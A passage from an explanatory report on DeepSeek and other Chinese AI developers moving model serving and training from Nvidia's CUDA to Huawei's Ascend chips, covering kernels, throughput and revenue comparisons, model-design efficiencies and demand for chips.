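DeepSeek already serves one of its models to the public on Huawei chips without Nvidia's software, and it has published figures on how well this works. Training is further behind. Chinese companies have trained some models wholly or partly on Chinese chips, but there is little evidence that they have done so with their largest models. DeepSeek itself reportedly tried training on Chinese chips and went back to Nvidia in 2025.

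### What CUDA does

CUDA consists of a programming language based on C++, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for Nvidia's GPUs, and a large collection of ready-made routines. Most AI developers use CUDA only indirectly, through a framework such as PyTorch. They can multiply two matrices with one line of code, and the framework picks a suitable kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator and performs one operation.

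Nvidia's cuDNN library supplies tuned kernels for common operations, and its NCCL library moves data between GPUs. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) calls this software the bedrock of AI research and notes that a generation of developers learned on it, which makes switching hard. Song Tae-seop reports that estimates of CUDA developers range from about 4 million to more than 7.5 million. The higher figure comes from Nvidia and includes users of related tools.

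Those developers have spent almost 20 years finding bugs and slow spots. Software for other chips has had less of this attention, which can make an enormous difference to performance. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports tests of one DeepSeek model on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei hardware, including a hundredfold performance improvement in 26 days. That is too little time to redesign a chip, so the gain must have come from software.

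### Moving one matrix multiplication to Ascend

When a model multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each number in the result requires a full row of the first and a full column of the second. A naive kernel that fetched these from memory every time would read about 137 billion numbers (2 × 4,096³), although the matrices contain only 34 million. The chip would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory.

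Kernels avoid this by computing the result in square tiles. For a tile of *T* × *T* numbers, the chip fetches *T* rows and *T* columns and uses each number *T* times. For matrices of size *n*, the total number of reads falls to

2*n*³/*T*,

which is about 1.07 billion for tiles of 128 × 128. Larger tiles would save more, but the running totals have to fit in a core's small local memory. At four bytes each they take up 64 KB for a tile of 128 × 128, and 256 KB for a tile twice as wide. The best tile size therefore depends on the chip.

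The Ascend 950 also divides the work differently. Its "cube" cores multiply matrices, while its "vector" cores do most of the other arithmetic, such as scaling the results. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports two vector cores for every cube core. A good kernel keeps both kinds busy by fetching the next tile while the cube core is still working on the current one. If a vector core picks up a tile too early, the answer is wrong, and if it waits too long, the chip sits idle. A programmer moving a kernel from an Nvidia GPU can keep the formula but has to rework how the data moves, what each core does and when.

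A kernel tuned for one version of the Ascend 950 may run inefficiently on another, because the versions have different numbers of cores. Shan and Patel ran a small memory-reading test on an Ascend 950PR with 56 vector cores. It took 182 nanoseconds when they split it into 56 pieces and 391 nanoseconds when they split it into 64, apparently because the last eight pieces had to wait for a second round.

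The software around the kernels also needs work. Many companies serve models with the open-source program vLLM, and volunteers and Huawei engineers maintain a version of it for Ascend. According to vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026), that version needed new code to run DeepSeek V4, including code for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones), managing stored results, splitting the work among machines and several custom operations.

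### CANN and TileLang

Huawei's alternative to CUDA is CANN, a software platform that runs AI programs on Ascend chips. It has its own low-level language, Ascend C, and communication library, HCCL. Most parts of Nvidia's software now have a Huawei counterpart.

| Job | On Nvidia | On Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | CUDA | CANN |
| Low-level programming | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| General communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
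| High-level kernel language | TileLang | TileLang |
| DeepSeek's matrix library | DeepGEMM | DeepGEMM-Ascend |
| DeepSeek's library for reaching experts on other chips | DeepEP | DeepEP-Ascend |

Recent DeepSeek models have supported Huawei's Ascend chips from release rather than weeks later. In early 2025, the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow needed a couple of weeks to get DeepSeek's R1 running on Huawei's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reported that V3.2-Exp supported CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend, on its first day in September 2025. V4 also had first-day support in April 2026.

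A model with first-day support runs on the chip, but it may run slowly or on very few chips. According to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, DeepSeek expected V4 to have throughput problems until Huawei shipped Ascend 950PR supernodes in large numbers in the second half of the year. The Ascend version of vLLM, which other companies would use, added full V4 support only in a test release in June.

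TileLang is a language for writing kernels at a higher level than CUDA C++ or Ascend C. Researchers at Peking University created it, and DeepSeek had used it for about a year by autumn 2026. In the matrix example, the programmer writes instructions to copy in two tiles, multiply them and add the result to a running total. The compiler turns these into code for the particular chip, including the scheduling and synchronisation that the programmer would otherwise work out by hand.

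In principle this reduces dependence on both CUDA and CANN, because developers can start from the same kernel description for either chip. But the Ascend tools are themselves built on CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). A company that moves to them would then depend on Huawei's platform instead of Nvidia's, though TileLang should make any later move easier.

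### The tools released on 30 September 2026

On 30 September DeepSeek published programming tools for Ascend chips and said Huawei had fully supported their development. The tools include the Ascend version of TileLang and five libraries. DeepGEMM handles matrix multiplication, DeepEP handles communication between chips, and FlashMLA handles attention over long texts. TileKernels covers routine arithmetic and memory operations, and DeepSelect selects the data a model needs.

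DeepSeek says every component corresponds to one it had earlier released for Nvidia, according to DoNews. The libraries match in what they do and how programmers call them. DeepGEMM-Ascend, for example, has the same programming interface as the Nvidia library, so a program can switch to it without changing its existing calls. DeepSeek also says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. TileLang kernels make up most of the kernels it used to train its V4 models.

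AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the target as a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips that the two companies optimised together. The supernode is much smaller than the 8,000-chip machine Huawei has announced, but large enough to run big models. Shan and Patel see the partnership as a trade, because Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to prove them on, while DeepSeek has the models and engineers but can't buy the computing power it wants.

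Song noted in October that DeepSeek had said some tests came close to the limits of the hardware but had published no comparison with Nvidia. A kernel can reach 95% of a slow chip's peak speed and still be slow, so the claim suggested that the software was efficient but didn't show how large the remaining gap with Nvidia was.

*DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) now supplies part of the missing comparison, citing figures from FlashMLA's documentation. For attention during prefill, the library reaches 425 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) on the Ascend 950 and 1,350 on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, so the Ascend runs at 31% of the B200's speed. While a model is generating its answer, the figures are 372 and 1,024, or 36%.

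After an update in late November, FlashMLA ran at 425 TFLOPS in prefill and 372 TFLOPS in generation, or 98.5% and 86.1% of the Ascend's peak arithmetic speed. Both results imply a peak of about 432 TFLOPS, so the figures are consistent. Better software can hardly make this prefill kernel any faster, because it already runs so close to the peak. Closing the rest of the gap would take a faster chip or a model that needs less attention arithmetic.

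### DeepSeek's live service on Ascend

On 1 December DeepSeek released the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the program that runs its models in production. The release included operating data from V4.1 Flash running on a 128-chip Ascend 950DT system, and some figures for an unnamed rival.

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival | Ascend as share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
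| New prompt tokens read per second, per card | 26,030 | about 78,000 | 33% |
| Tokens generated per second, per card | not given | not given | 42% |
| Revenue per card per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

The 42% comes from CFi.CN, a market-news site, and is the least certain entry. Zhao (赵) infers that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because the only Nvidia chips DeepInfer supports are in that family. Song, who gives the dollar figures of $17.60 and $47.50, identifies the rival only as Blackwell.

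The service looks fast for users. The average prompt was about 98,000 tokens long, yet half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds and 90% within 459. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, far faster than anyone reads.

These figures come from only two hours of live traffic, from 16:00 to 18:00 on 1 December. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that the Ascend system carries large-scale user traffic, though DeepSeek didn't say what share.

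The code DeepSeek released supports only offline inference, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*. DeepSeek left out its systems for storing and reusing earlier results, separating prefill from generation, and balancing load between copies of the model. A company could use the code to test the kernels, but it would have to build the missing parts to reproduce the live service.

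### The 37% revenue figure

DeepSeek's revenue figure is a calculation based on its API prices. Nobody necessarily paid the 117.9 yuan, since the company also serves free users. 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, sets out the assumptions: off-peak prices, a load of 80% and a system in which 97.2% of incoming tokens are already in storage. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million stored ones. For a card that only reads prompts, an hour at full load would bring in:

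- New input: 26,030 × 3,600 ≈ 93.7 million tokens, worth 93.7 yuan
- Stored input: 97.2/2.8 times as many, or about 3.25 billion tokens, worth 65.1 yuan
- Total: 158.8 yuan, or 127.0 yuan at 80% load

大G看科技 divides DeepSeek's 117.9 yuan between new and stored input in these same proportions, 59% and 41%. That can't be right, because it leaves no revenue for output tokens. More likely, 117.9 yuan is an average over the whole system, including the cards that generate output. Those cards would earn roughly 97 yuan an hour at 80% load if each generates 8,400 tokens per second at full load and output costs 4 yuan per million tokens. The published figure lies between 97 and 127, which is consistent with a system-wide average.

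The choice of prices matters less for the comparison with Nvidia. Using the peak prices that applied during those two hours would double the Ascend figure to 235.8 yuan, but it would double the Nvidia figure too. As long as both systems have the same prices, load and mix of requests, the 37% reflects how many tokens each card can process. It falls between the 33% for reading prompts and the 42% for writing answers.

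Whether 37% is enough depends on cost. An Ascend card is the better investment if buying and running it costs less than 37% as much as buying and running the Nvidia card. Epoch AI assumes an Ascend card costs $20,000. Counting only the purchase price, Ascend is then the better investment if the Nvidia card costs more than about $54,000. A server with eight B300s costs $1 million or more in China, or at least $125,000 per GPU. Ascend is therefore probably a much better investment for a Chinese company that would have to buy Nvidia's chips on the black market. A company that can buy them at normal prices and pays a lot for electricity might choose Nvidia.

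DeepSeek's measurements also help estimate how much hardware its OpenRouter traffic would need. With 97.2% of tokens in storage, one Ascend card can handle almost 930,000 input tokens per second. DeepSeek's record week of 100 trillion tokens averaged 165 million per second, so about 180 cards at full load could have read all of it. With only 90% in storage, it would have taken about 635. Generating the answers and handling busy hours would take more cards.

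### Why the gap depends on the number of users

钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares the two chips at different levels of use. Its values are approximate because they were read off charts in DeepSeek's documentation. In both tests DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 cards and used the same settings.

| Users per card | Ascend, tokens per second per card | B200, tokens per second per card | Ascend as share of B200 |
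|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The Ascend has 18% of the B200's 8-bit arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth. If memory limited both chips, the ratio would be about 50%, so the 93% must have another cause. At that level, both systems probably spend much of their time on fixed delays, such as starting kernels and exchanging messages, which a faster chip doesn't shorten much. As the number of users grows, the B200 can use its extra capacity, while the Ascend has little left.

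DeepSeek can't afford to run its cards with only eight users each. 钛媒体 estimates that the live service runs at about 64 users per card, because its speed of 138 tokens per second is close to the roughly 130 that each user got in the test at that load. The ratio between Ascend and Nvidia at 64 users per card is 47%, close to CFi.CN's 42%. A single figure for the gap between them is therefore incomplete without the number of users per card.

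### MiniMax M4

MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December and has adapted it to the Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need at least fifteen 96 GB chips just to hold its parameters, so it depends heavily on fast communication between chips.

The state newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph reports that each Ascend 950DT chip generated 1,589 tokens per second in tests, with each user receiving 100 tokens per second. That is about 16 users per chip. The newspaper says the chip's throughput was roughly three times that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has only 13% of the GB300's arithmetic speed.

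The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it can't show that Ascend is better than the GB300. M4's design may need much less work per token than Kimi's, in which case M4 would be even faster on the Nvidia chip. The comparison does show that a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters can run at a useful speed on Chinese hardware. MiniMax reportedly serves real users on Ascend too, but the figure of 1,589 tokens comes from a test.

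### Why training is harder

Training begins with the same calculations as inference, then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. If the forward step multiplies two matrices, *C* = *AB*, the backward step needs two further multiplications. Writing d*X* for the effect of a small change in *X* on the model's error,

d*A* = d*C* · *B*ᵀ and d*B* = *A*ᵀ · d*C*.

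Training takes about three times as much matrix arithmetic per token as reading a prompt, and it needs more kernels. Errors in training are also harder to notice. A faulty inference kernel usually produces visibly bad text, but a slightly inaccurate training kernel can update billions of parameters incorrectly for days before the results look odd.

The chips must also stay in step. After each batch of data they combine their results and update the parameters, and none can go on until the slowest has finished. Suppose that each of *N* chips has a small, independent probability *p* of being late in any step. The chance that something delays the step is

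1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each chip has a one in 10,000 chance of a delay in any given step, a group of eight chips has a delay in fewer than 0.1% of steps, while a cluster of 10,000 chips has a delay in 63% of steps. One slow chip holds up the whole run, so a company needs reliable communication software, quick fault detection and frequent backups of the model.

Developers usually divide training into pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and takes less computation. A statement that a company "trained" a model on Chinese chips may refer to either stage, or to part of one.

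Post-training can be a good place to start moving away from Nvidia's software. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model generates many answers and the software adjusts the model's parameters towards the better ones. Generating the answers is inference, which Ascend already does well. The software must then send the new parameters to the chips that generate the answers. Since June 2026, the Ascend version of vLLM has been able to send them through HCCL, without CUDA or NCCL. Xinhua Daily Telegraph reports that M4's speed makes large-scale reinforcement learning cheaper for MiniMax.

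### Models trained on Chinese chips

In the South China Morning Post article *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) wrote in June that inference on Chinese chips was common, but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Companies were experimenting with using Chinese chips for the stages before inference. The article's headline refers to five models trained on local chips, and its keywords name GLM-Image, LongCat-2.0-Preview, BitCPM-CANN, EvoPhys-World and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

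Given Shen's verdict on pre-training, a place on that list can't mean that a flagship model was trained entirely on Chinese hardware. According to Song, Huawei says developers used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4. Huawei doesn't say how large that part was, and it has an obvious interest in the claim.

The Chinese chips' role is clearer in two earlier cases. Ant Group, a financial technology company, trained its Ling model on a cluster that mixed Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips to train Qianfan-VL, a model that handles images and text. Hugging Face describes Baidu's work as continued pre-training, which is further training of an existing model. Baidu showed that thousands of its chips can work together in training, but not that they can train a large model from scratch.

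The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had failed to complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The report relied on unnamed sources and concerns an older generation of Ascend chips and software. Still, DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers for this work, so the difficulty was probably not due to a lack of skill.

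Later claims are bolder. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips, and Z.ai reportedly trains its GLM models at a site that has only Chinese chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a wider move towards training on Chinese chips. But in the same article, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gives M4 only 50 points out of 100 and blames a shortage of computing power. Companies also need enough Ascend chips to benefit much from software that works on them.

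DeepSeek may soon try again to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. 赵 cites several sources who say it will train its next major model on the next generation of Ascend. Huawei expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps in 2027. DeepSeek now has Ascend versions of its training kernels, which it lacked in 2025, but it has not yet reported a long training run that used them.

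## Can better model design reduce the number of chips needed?

Better model design can greatly reduce the number of chips needed for a given amount of work. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash uses about half the arithmetic of a conventional layout to read a prompt, and about a quarter of the fast memory that its predecessor, V4-Flash, used to store a conversation. DeepSeek may still need more chips in total, because cheaper processing increases demand.

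*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes several savings. Some reduce the load on a chip's arithmetic units and others reduce the load on its memory, so they don't all help the same chips.

| Design feature | Arithmetic | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Data movement | Helps most where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Far less per token | No saving, and the whole model must fit | More messages between chips | Arithmetic is weak |
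| Encoder–decoder split | Nearly half in prefill | No saving by itself | Little change | Arithmetic is weak |
| Engram lookup | Little change | Up to 196 GB moves to ordinary memory | About 12 KB fetched per token | HBM is scarce |
| Sparse attention with a shared cache | Far less in long chats | A quarter as much per stored token | A quarter as much to transfer | Either is short |
| Drafting tokens ahead | Somewhat more | Slightly more | Fewer readings of the model | Memory is slow |

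### Using a few experts at a time

V4.1 Flash's main network has 552 billion parameters in 40 layers. Each layer has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, from which a small calculation picks 6 for each token. Each token therefore uses less than 2% of a layer's experts. Including attention and the other shared parts, the model uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes. At two operations per parameter, that is about 32 billion operations, compared with 1.1 trillion if it used the whole network.

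Running only some of the experts for each token suits chips with weak arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need any expert and the chips have to hold them all. At one byte per parameter, the network alone fills six of Huawei's 96 GB Ascend 950DTs, and conversations need additional memory. The network takes up nearly twice as much memory as its predecessor, V4-Flash, which had 284 billion parameters.

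A busy service also loses much of the saving in memory reads. If *B* tokens choose their experts evenly and independently, the share of a layer's experts that at least one of them needs is

1 − (1 − 6/384)^*B*.

One token uses 1.6% of the experts, 64 tokens use about 64%, and 256 tokens use 98%. At 256 tokens, the chips read almost the whole model at every step, yet each expert processes an average of only four tokens. An operator needs thousands of simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy. Mixture of experts therefore works best on large groups of closely linked chips, and a small company with a few servers benefits less.

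V4.1 Flash guesses ahead to produce more tokens each time it reads its weights from memory. A small add-on drafts five tokens, and the main model checks several of them in one pass. Wrong guesses waste computation, so the software adjusts how many it checks according to the load on the system. The 950DT has less computing power relative to its memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H200, so it probably gains less from this method.

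### Reading a prompt with half the model

In a conventional model, every prompt token must pass through every layer, because each layer stores results that later tokens need. DeepSeek divided V4.1 Flash's 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder, which processes the prompt, and a 20-layer decoder, which is needed mainly to generate output. The model computes the decoder's long-range stored results directly from the encoder's output, with one small multiplication per token. Most prompt tokens can therefore stop at layer 20, and the model uses 8 billion parameters for each of them instead of 16 billion.

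The last part of the prompt is an exception. Each layer also looks closely at the most recent 128 tokens, and for these it needs results of its own. Rebuilding them exactly would mean running the last 2,560 tokens (20 × 128) through the decoder. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and accepts an approximation, which it says has a negligible effect on the answers. For a prompt of *N* new tokens, the number of times a token passes through a layer falls from 40*N* to

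20*N* + 20 × 128.

That is a saving of almost exactly half for 100,000 tokens, but only 37% for 500.

The split suits Huawei's prefill chip, the 950PR, but does not by itself reduce the need for HBM, which is scarce. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, points out that a model of this type stores as much per token as before unless its designers also shrink the cache.

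The gain over V4-Flash is smaller than "half" suggests. V4-Flash used 13 billion parameters for every token, read or written. V4.1 Flash uses fewer for reading and more for writing, so leaving attention aside, it saves arithmetic only when

8*i* + 16*o* < 13*i* + 13*o*, or *o* < 5*i*/3,

where *i* is the number of new input tokens and *o* the number of output tokens. A coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, might read 10,000 new tokens and write 500. V4.1 Flash does that with 36% less arithmetic than V4-Flash. A person who asks a 100-token question and gets a 2,000-token answer costs DeepSeek 20% more. The new design helps developers' agents far more than it helps short chats in the free app.

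### Looking up common phrases

V4.1 Flash has another 196 billion parameters in Engram, essentially a set of very large tables. Language models normally use several early layers to identify a familiar run of tokens, such as a famous name, as one thing. Engram takes the last two, three and four tokens and applies a hash, a formula that turns any short sequence into a position in a table. It fetches the entry stored there, which the model gives little weight if it doesn't fit the context.

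DeepSeek's settings imply that the model fetches 48 entries of 256 one-byte numbers for each token, or about 12 KB of the tables' 196 GB. The entries' positions depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the entries before the model needs them. It can't fetch experts early, because the choice of expert depends on calculations the model has only just made. The tables can therefore sit in the server's ordinary memory instead of HBM, which frees as much HBM as two 950DTs have. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed a model by less than 3% in tests. LMSYS (2026) describes a setting in the serving program SGLang that lets other companies keep V4.1 Flash's tables in ordinary memory too.

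Lookup can replace only some of a model's computation. Cheng and colleagues held total size and arithmetic per token constant and varied how the parameters not used for a given token were divided between experts and tables. Models did best with 20–25% of these parameters in tables, and putting nearly all of them there hurt performance on tasks that depend on reasoning. V4.1 Flash is close to the best range, with about 27%. The tables save HBM mainly when the model is serving users, since DeepSeek kept them in GPU memory when the model was generating answers for reinforcement learning.

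### Storing and searching long conversations

V4.1 Flash's handling of long conversations is the part of its design most directly relevant to the HBM shortage. Most of its layers attend to only 512 selected entries from the stored conversation and the latest 128 tokens, however long the conversation is. Many layers also share one set of stored entries and one selection. Some layers still have to search the full history to make the selection, so the work grows with length, but going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

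DeepSeek gives the size of the shared cache as 890 bytes per token, and the published settings show where that comes from:

- **Content:** 512 four-bit numbers and 32 one-byte scale factors take up 288 bytes.
- **Search key:** 128 four-bit numbers and 4 one-byte scale factors take up 68 bytes, for a total of 356 bytes per entry.
- **Entries per token:** the encoder keeps three sets in which one entry covers two tokens, and the decoder keeps one set with an entry for every token, so there are 2.5 entries per token.
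- **Total:** 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

If each of the 38 layers that use this cache kept its own set, the cache would hold 29 entries per token and be almost 12 times as large.

A 100,000-token conversation takes up 89 MB at this rate, so 10 GB of spare HBM could hold about 112 of them, compared with about 28 for V4-Flash. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much memory per token, so the same conversation would have needed 39 GB. A smaller cache also reduces the data sent between chips when one group processes the prompt and another generates the answer.

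DeepSeek doesn't need new chips to use the four-bit format. The software converts most of the stored numbers to a longer format before calculating with them, so the chip doesn't have to support four-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek also keeps copies on solid-state drives, where V4.1 Flash needs an eighth of the space that V4-Flash did. It guarantees to keep them for at least 72 hours. In November, some free users lost access to conversations that had been idle for 72 hours. DeepSeek hasn't linked the two, but the match supports the idea that it deleted the stored results and then refused to process long histories again.

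These savings could reduce accuracy, because the selection may miss an entry that matters and the rebuilt results are approximate. DeepSeek found no systematic loss of quality in its tests but warns that errors could still occur in untested cases.

### A cost example

Stored results lower developers' bills. At launch, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.003 per million stored ones during off-peak hours, and twice as much at peak times (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

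Suppose an agent sends the same 100,000-token context 50 times, for a total of 5 million input tokens. Ignoring output and anything new in each request, it pays off-peak:

- **Without caching:** 5 million × $0.15 per million = $0.75
- **With caching:** 0.1 million × $0.15 per million + 4.9 million × $0.003 per million = $0.015 + $0.0147 ≈ $0.03

Caching makes the job about 25 times cheaper. It cuts the tokens the chips must process from scratch by a factor of 50, but the cost falls by less because there is also a charge for reading stored tokens.

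Price is only a rough guide to computation, however. DeepSeek charges twice as much for the same request on a weekday morning in Beijing as in the evening, although the chips do the same work. DeepSeek (2026) says in its launch announcement that the peak rates are meant to balance demand. Price is an even rougher guide when comparing companies. At the prices Franzen gives for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the cached job would cost $1.77, or 60 times as much, but K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, only 13 times as many as V4.1 Flash uses to read. The rest of the gap must come from other factors, such as profit margins, chip costs and the size of the cache.

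### Can the cheaper model do the same work?

A model that needs less computation saves chips only if it can replace one that needs more. DeepSeek evidently thinks V4.1 Flash can do this, because it announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4-Pro, its larger model, to V4.1 Flash until a new Pro version was ready. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so each redirected request takes roughly a sixth of the arithmetic V4-Pro would need for input and a third for output.

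DeepSeek's own tests mostly support the change for programming. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4.1 Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks and V4-Pro solved 62.7%. But a smaller network seems to hold fewer facts. Before post-training, V4.1 Flash answered 42.3% of questions correctly on a factual recall test, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro. V4.1 Flash also trails the best US models on hard scientific work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert knowledge, it scored 31.2%, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

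A company can also reduce the number of chips it needs by having its model generate fewer tokens. V4.1 Flash has an effort setting from 1 to 100 that controls how long the model reasons. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 improved the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% but took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings of 60–80 gave most of the improvement with less than half the tokens used at 100. Lowering the default setting would be one of the simplest ways for a service short of chips to reduce its use of them.

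### Similar designs at Xiaomi and MiniMax

Other Chinese developers are working on the same bottlenecks. *HySparse2* (Wei, Gao et al., 2026), from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, combines a split network with a smaller shared cache. The researchers calculate that, for a million-token prompt, an 80-billion-parameter test model needs 2.9 times less prefill arithmetic than their previous design and 5 times less than an older one. Its cache takes up 2.69 GB, compared with 6.72 GB for the previous design and 12.09 GB for the older one.

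Xiaomi's version can skip the entire upper half of the network when it reads a prompt, because it has no separate short-range results to rebuild there. The machines that handle this step need to hold only 25 of the model's 49 layers, which saves memory as well as arithmetic. The test model was better than its predecessors at finding information in long texts, but its results on general tests were mixed. These are calculated savings, and Wei and colleagues don't report how much faster the model runs on a real chip.

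*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports measured speeds for a method that attends only to selected blocks of a long text. MiniMax uses the method in its M3 model. In a 109-billion-parameter model with a million tokens of context, it cut the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4. On Nvidia's H800, prefill became 14.2 times as fast and decoding 7.6 times as fast. The speedups are smaller than the cut in arithmetic, probably because selecting blocks and moving data also take time. Xiaomi's savings, which were calculated rather than timed, may also be smaller in practice.

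### Training with less computation

DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency goes back to V3, released in December 2024. The company reported that training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $5.576 million. This cost covers one successful run and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the cost of owning the chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers.

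V4.1 Flash's final run was also modest. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter and token, so the total is about

6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 operations.

If 10,000 Ascend 950DTs averaged 30% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they could do this in about 18 days. The estimate leaves out attention, image processing and all post-training, and DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what hardware it used. Still, the estimate suggests that Huawei's chips are fast enough at arithmetic for a Chinese company to train a model like V4.1 Flash on them. More likely obstacles are poor reliability over a long run and having too few chips left over for experiments.

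Moonshot reports a larger gain in training. *Kimi K3* (2026) credits a new form of attention, a sparser mixture of experts and better data with making K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure measures how much the model improves for a given amount of computation. Running K3 still takes a lot of hardware, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and, for each token, uses more than six times as many parameters as V4.1 Flash does when generating text.

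### When cheaper tokens increase demand

A company's need for chips is its workload multiplied by the chip time each unit of work takes. If a new model design makes chips *g* times as productive and use grows by a factor of *u*, the company needs *u*/*g* times as many chips. The design therefore reduces the number of chips needed only if use grows less than productivity.

Use of DeepSeek's models seems to have grown faster than their efficiency. V4.1 Flash uses 1.6 times fewer parameters than V4-Flash to read a token, but its weekly traffic on OpenRouter nearly quadrupled in the two months before the November limits. Similarly, Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

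Low costs also encourage resellers to give the model away. 凤凰网's *OpenCode宣布DeepSeek V4.1 Flash免费提供，支持200K上下文* (2026) reports that the coding service OpenCode raised subscribers' allowance for V4.1 Flash from $15 to $60 in September and to $80 on 12 October, then made a version of the model free three days later. Users of another host, Ollama, reported speeds that reached about 490 tokens per second but fell to 50 or 60 between midday and the afternoon. These anecdotal reports are consistent with a service that gets congested at busy hours.

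Price can't explain all of this growth. V4.1 Flash is also more capable than V4-Flash, and developers may have switched to it for that reason. Some of the growth came from work that other models would have done. When a developer moves a job from a much larger model to V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek needs more chips, even though the total needed worldwide may fall.

Efficiency gains can also raise AI companies' own demand for chips. CSIS quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that companies put such gains entirely into training smarter models because those models are so valuable. Given Liang Wenfeng's priorities, DeepSeek would probably use any chips freed by V4.1 Flash to train models.

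Publishing efficiency methods also makes it harder for Chinese companies to offset export controls, because US companies can use the same methods. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash's weights and a detailed description of its design, and MiniMax published its attention software with co-authors from institutions that include Nvidia. CSIS reported in early 2025 that US companies were already adapting DeepSeek's earlier techniques. If a method doubles the output of every chip, a company with 100,000 chips gains ten times as much output as a company with 10,000, and the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Chinese companies also borrow from published research. DeepSeek's encoder–decoder split builds on YOCO, a design that other researchers published in 2024.

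A company that is turning users away can use extra output immediately, whatever its competitors gain. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash lets it serve more users at a lower cost, and the November limits are consistent with that. With V4-Flash, the same chips would have processed fewer long prompts and held a quarter as many long conversations in the same cache space, so DeepSeek would probably have had to limit users sooner or more severely.

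Engram and the smaller cache should also help companies running on Huawei's Ascend chips more than US companies, because they ease a shortage of HBM. Huawei is short of it, while US companies can buy Nvidia's latest chips, which have plenty.

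## Have US export controls hastened the move to Chinese chips or held it back?

US export controls have probably both hastened the move to Chinese chips and held it back. They gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips by cutting off Nvidia's best ones, but they also made Chinese chips harder to produce by restricting memory and chip-making equipment.
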